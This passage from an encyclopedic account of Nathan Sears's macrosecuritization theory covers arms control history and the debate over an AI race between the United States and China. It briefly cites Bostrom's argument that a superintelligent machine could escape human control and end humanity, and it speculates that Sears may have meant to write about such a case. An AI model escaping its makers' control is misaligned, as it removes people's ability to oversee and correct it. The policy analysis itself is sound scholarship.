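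Belfield also asks why Sears left out the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which Belfield considers an excellent example of great power consensus. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each. They reasoned that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and in a crisis the side with the shield might be tempted to strike first.

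This omission matters more than the dispute over the Convention. Each government could accept the limits to ensure its own country's survival, without any appeal to humanity. If the treaty made nuclear war less likely, national securitization led two rivals to restrain themselves over an existential threat, which Sears's theory gives little reason to expect. He might have replied that the treaty left deterrence and thousands of warheads in place, but so did the responses to proliferation and nuclear winter, which he counted as successes.

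A related dispute concerns the definition of macrosecuritization failure. A 2024 essay used Sears's theory in a debate about artificial intelligence, arguing that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is dangerous by definition. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and that this definition was poorly chosen because it builds the bad outcome into the term. The essay's author replied that the claim open to dispute is whether national securitization causes the failure, and that anyone who accepts that it does has already accepted that the danger remains. He conceded that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was slippery, because he could imagine states taking effective action even if macrosecuritization failed.

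The reply answers the charge of circularity, because a historian can find out which narrative prevailed in a government and then check separately whether the danger fell. But the concession shows that Sears's term combines two outcomes, whether the great powers accept that humanity is under threat and whether they do enough about it. One can happen without the other, so a theory of why great powers reach consensus would not automatically explain why people end up safer. In the atomic case they did neither. With biological weapons they agreed on a ban, but one of them secretly made the danger worse. With missile defence they may have reduced the danger without the shared belief.

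It's also unclear how much action is "sufficient". Uchaev and Kvartalnov, two scholars at MGIMO University in Moscow, offer a relevant calculation in *Темпоральный подход к проблеме устойчивости ядерной анархии* (2022), an article on whether a world of sovereign states can survive with nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, which over a century comes to 63 per cent, the same as in the example of ten states with dangerous programmes. If the annual chance instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about 5 per cent. They consider both assumptions equally implausible, since the risk seems to rise and fall in cycles. Still, the comparison suggests that a series of modest agreements could do a lot of good if each built on the last,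 even though any one of them might look like a failure on its own.

### A rival explanation

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), the same two scholars, Uchaev and Kvartalnov, offer a different explanation for the failure of the atomic negotiations. They argue that sovereign states depend on the idea of an indefinite future in which the nation continues from one generation to the next. Warning that nuclear weapons could end humanity challenges this idea and undermines the legitimacy of a system of states that cannot remove the danger. Policymakers who work within that system therefore tend to "eternalize" the threat, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this in the debates on atomic control in the 1940s and in the climate negotiations of 1987–1992.

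Their earlier article, which appeared in English as *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023), applies the idea to later nuclear history, including the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and the attempts to devise strategies for fighting a nuclear war. Both make more sense if one thinks of nuclear weapons as a problem states can manage.

Sears argues that a leader can fully believe the bomb threatens humanity and still fear the rival more, whereas Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the leader comes to see the bomb as less than a threat to humanity's future. Baruch's speech fits Sears better, since he described the danger in stark terms while defending a plan that protected the American position. Stalin said publicly in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war, which sounds much like eternalization.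 But he had also made building one an urgent national priority, so fear of the United States probably explains his policy better than his public remarks do.

Sears's theory has the advantage of explaining why outcomes differ. The pressure to eternalize exists wherever there are sovereign states, so it cannot by itself explain why governments acted on the ozone layer but not on the climate. Uchaev and Kvartalnov partly avoid this problem by denying that any attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, whereas Sears counted non-proliferation and nuclear winter among the successes. But Uchaev and Kvartalnov's theory better explains why those successes went no further than making nuclear arsenals smaller or confining them to fewer countries, while the arsenals were still accepted as a permanent part of international life.

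Sears thought that great powers could act for humanity while remaining sovereign, if conditions favoured it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov think that taking the danger seriously pushes the world towards an authority above states, and that refusing to makes nuclear war easier to contemplate and more likely. If they are right, agreements among sovereign great powers can only delay a catastrophe.

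## Artificial intelligence in his work and in its later use

Artificial intelligence was the third long case in Sears's dissertation and the only one still unfolding when he wrote. The abstract, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, dates the case from 2014 to the present, meaning 2022. He counted it as a failure because the great powers had come to treat AI as a way to get ahead of one another. The public record of those years gives a fair idea of what he was describing, though he may have weighed it differently.

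In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control and end humanity. *November 2014 Newsletter* (Galef, 2014), written for the newly founded Future of Life Institute, lists articles in the Financial Times and other outlets that featured Bostrom or Elon Musk on AI. The institute issued an open letter the following January. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) reported that the signatories included co-founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, and experts at IBM. The signatories pledged to coordinate progress so that AI did not grow beyond humanity's control.

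Governments mostly talked about competing for leadership in AI. China's 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Vladimir Putin told Russian students that September that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes a US commission's warning that American "technological predominance" was under threat, and raises the possibility of an "AI cold war dynamic" that would draw resources away from existential risks. In October 2022, the month Sears defended his dissertation, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

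Sears's three conditions all pointed towards rivalry. China was catching up with the United States, the companies and armed forces that wanted AI had far more influence than the researchers who feared it, and leaders such as Putin described it as a prize. But it's less clear that anyone had yet fully attempted macrosecuritization. Sears's definition requires a warning that presents extraordinary action as the way to survive, and the 2015 letter mainly called for more research. Governments had no equivalent of the 1946 plan for international control to reject.

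The same institute made a much clearer attempt on 22 March 2023, six days after Sears died. It published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, imposed by governments if the companies refused. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both would have been better tests of his theory than anything in the period he studied.

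Sears was planning to write more about AI. According to Belfield's *Nathan Sears*, in early 2023 he was proposing a paper titled "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics". Its subtitle named two scenarios, one about superintelligence and one about a "doomsday machine". The main title alludes to a book by the realist John Mearsheimer, who argues that anarchy pushes even states that only want safety to seek dominance. In Cold War writing, a doomsday machine was an imaginary device that would destroy the world automatically if an enemy attacked. Sears may have meant to compare an AI that escapes its makers' control with one that states deliberately connect to their weapons, but this is a guess, because only the paper's title is known.

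### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

The best-known use of his theory in debates about AI is the 2024 essay whose wording led to the argument about circular definitions. It criticized *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published that June. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence within the decade. He thought that the American government would end up running the effort to build it, which he called "the Project", and that the United States had to build it before China did.

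The critic mainly argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he said he was describing. Aschenbrenner himself said the last stages would be so expensive that they might need an enormous government programme. A government will spend that much only if it thinks national survival is at stake, so persuading officials that it is makes the Project more likely. A rival that sees the Project under way then has a reason to start its own. Without such persuasion, the critic argued, superintelligence might take much longer to arrive, and states could agree to a pause by giving up spending they had never much wanted.

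He supported this by counting words in *Situational Awareness*, where "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary would steal a powerful model.

Counts like these are a crude way to find out what a writer wants to protect. One reader objected that Aschenbrenner saw an American lead as a means of safeguarding humanity's future, and that he valued democracy because he didn't claim to know which values were right. The critic answered that the motive makes little difference if the policy is the same. This is a reasonable answer about consequences, but it means Sears's two narratives are harder to tell apart than they look, because a person can sincerely want to protect humanity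 and believe that winning is the way to do it.

The critic also argued that governments could come to see AI as a threat to humanity. Physicists campaigned for control of the bomb only after they had built it and lost much of their access, whereas people worried about AI already had money and posts in government. Leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies had. A moratorium would also affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels. Perhaps most importantly, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody would have to surrender it, as the Americans would have had to surrender the bomb in 1946.

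The argument about companies has held up least well. A company can admit that its product might be catastrophic and still say that the country must build it first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security gives policymakers "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It quotes Amazon telling the American government in 2025 that national security was best served by "technological dynamism and open markets".

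### Narratives and incentives

Aschenbrenner had anticipated the hope for a treaty. He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a delay of a few months could leave them behind permanently. Any agreement would be unstable, because each side could break out of it quickly and would expect the other to do so. In his view, the great powers would race because of their situation, however they described it. The critic admitted that he had overlooked this passage and called the instability of agreements the strongest argument against his own position.

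However, incentives and narratives are not entirely separate. Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 100, dominance through AI at 130 and extinction at zero, and its rival has agreed to hold back. Racing is worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of a fatal accident below about 23 per cent. It will break the agreement if it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, since racing is then worth 117 on average, but keep it if it thinks the chance is 40 per cent, which lowers that value to 78. Leaders' beliefs about the danger therefore change what is in their interest, which is close to what Sears thought.

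But a government that puts the risk at 40 per cent may still race if it expects its rival to, since holding back would expose it to defeat as well as the same accident. Convincing leaders that AI threatens everyone is therefore not enough. They also need a way to know what the other side is doing, which was already the hard part in 1946. AI may be easier to monitor during the largest training runs, which need huge data centres, but harder once a model is finished, because anyone can copy it.

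The critic also replied that an unstable treaty would not make the Project a good idea. Governments could also regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, without declaring an emergency. Aschenbrenner's side could answer that ordinary regulation in one country would not restrain a rival. His case also relied on a lead of a year or two giving the United States time to make its systems safe. The critic doubted that a security establishment would use the time that way. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

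Another objection was that AI is too unusual for comparisons with ozone or anthrax to be very informative. The critic considered historical analogies useful but limited. That seems right, and the limits matter most for confident forecasts based on Sears's ten cases, which include few clear successes.

The two sides also drew different conclusions from the danger of war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival might attack before it was built. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues from this that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and adds that even a successful project might not keep its lead, because rivals may be able to steal the finished model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to turn the same danger into a source of stability. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power would refrain from a bid for dominance because it would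 expect the others to sabotage it.

Both works appeal to national interest and recommend some restraint, so they are hard to reconcile with Sears's theory in the same way as the 1972 limits on missile defences. Sabotage is a much more dangerous basis for restraint than a treaty, though, because a government has to guess how close its rival is and whether attacking a data centre will start a war.

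### What American institutions say about AI

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the two narratives in 25 American texts. Both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, and their study appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. They cite Sears's dissertation for the conflict between national securitization and macrosecuritization. They also thank the critic of *Situational Awareness* for his comments, so their use of the theory is not wholly independent.

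The texts came from government bodies, scientific and technical groups or experts, and two news organizations, CNN and the New York Times. The researchers tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They also separated talk of threats, which justifies exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which justifies precautions, much the same distinction that Hobson and Corry draw. Combining this with the question of who needs protection gives four types of text:

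| | Protecting the nation | Protecting humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | National Security Commission on AI report; *Situational Awareness* | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction |
| Risk | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists |

The government texts differed widely. In Biden's order, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of the codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In the commission's report, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent. The report also mentioned China 696 times. Two of the 25 texts used no security language of either kind. Most of the scientific and technical texts were written in the name of humanity.

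This fits Sears's second condition, since it suggests that the narrative depends a good deal on which domestic group is speaking. But the researchers chose government documents that treated AI as a matter of national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so unsurprisingly most of them used the language of security. The study also didn't examine whether any audience accepted what was said.

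It also does not cover China. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China by mapping which words occur together. In the Chinese texts, the word *ānquán*, which can mean safety or security, appears 196 times and is the most connected of the twenty terms listed. The others include "service provider", "classification" and "content", and none refers to an enemy. This is the vocabulary of product regulation, and public rules would use it whatever the army was planning, so they are weak evidence about how China's leaders see the rivalry.

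Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disagree with Sears about the effects of national securitization. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology. It would be acting to protect its own citizens, but everyone else would be safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can help. If the US government makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft, criminals will also find them harder to steal. The researchers conclude that how a threat is framed and which measures are chosen matter more than whether the aim is to protect a nation or humanity. They would prefer governments to manage AI as a risk and eventually through ordinary politics, which would also avoid some of the emergency powers that worried Hobson and Corry.

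The study's argument works best for dangers from third parties. When states fear a rival's success, their natural response is to go faster, and the study accepts that national securitization then makes agreement harder.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, also extends Sears's work, examining why nuclear weapons became permanent. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that when the bomb was new, leaders did not agree that it threatened humanity. By the time the danger was widely recognized, states had built their security around the bomb and giving it up had become difficult. Nuclear deterrence also seems unlikely to fail in any given year, so each generation keeps the benefits and passes most of the risk to the next.

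The author thinks this is "possibly" true of AI too. Each more powerful system might bring large profits and a small chance of disaster, so building one more always looks worthwhile. The author doubts that researchers will learn to make superintelligence safe once and for all. Many people expect them to, and if they did, the danger would pass and the comparison with nuclear weapons would fail. If the comparison holds, the critic of *Situational Awareness* was right to see an advantage in acting before superintelligence exists, but leaders are also hardest to convince then.

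### Events since 2023

Sears did not live to see the following events, so he did not apply his test to them himself. Governments have moved somewhat towards treating AI as a common danger. In November 2023 the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that mentioned the potential for "catastrophic" harm. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the same month, however, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 about "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, wrote in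 June 2026 that there was "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries.

AI would still count as a failure by Sears's test. The Bletchley declaration and the agreement on nuclear weapons suggest that both governments will sometimes treat AI as a common danger, but they don't commit either country to slowing down or letting the other inspect its work.
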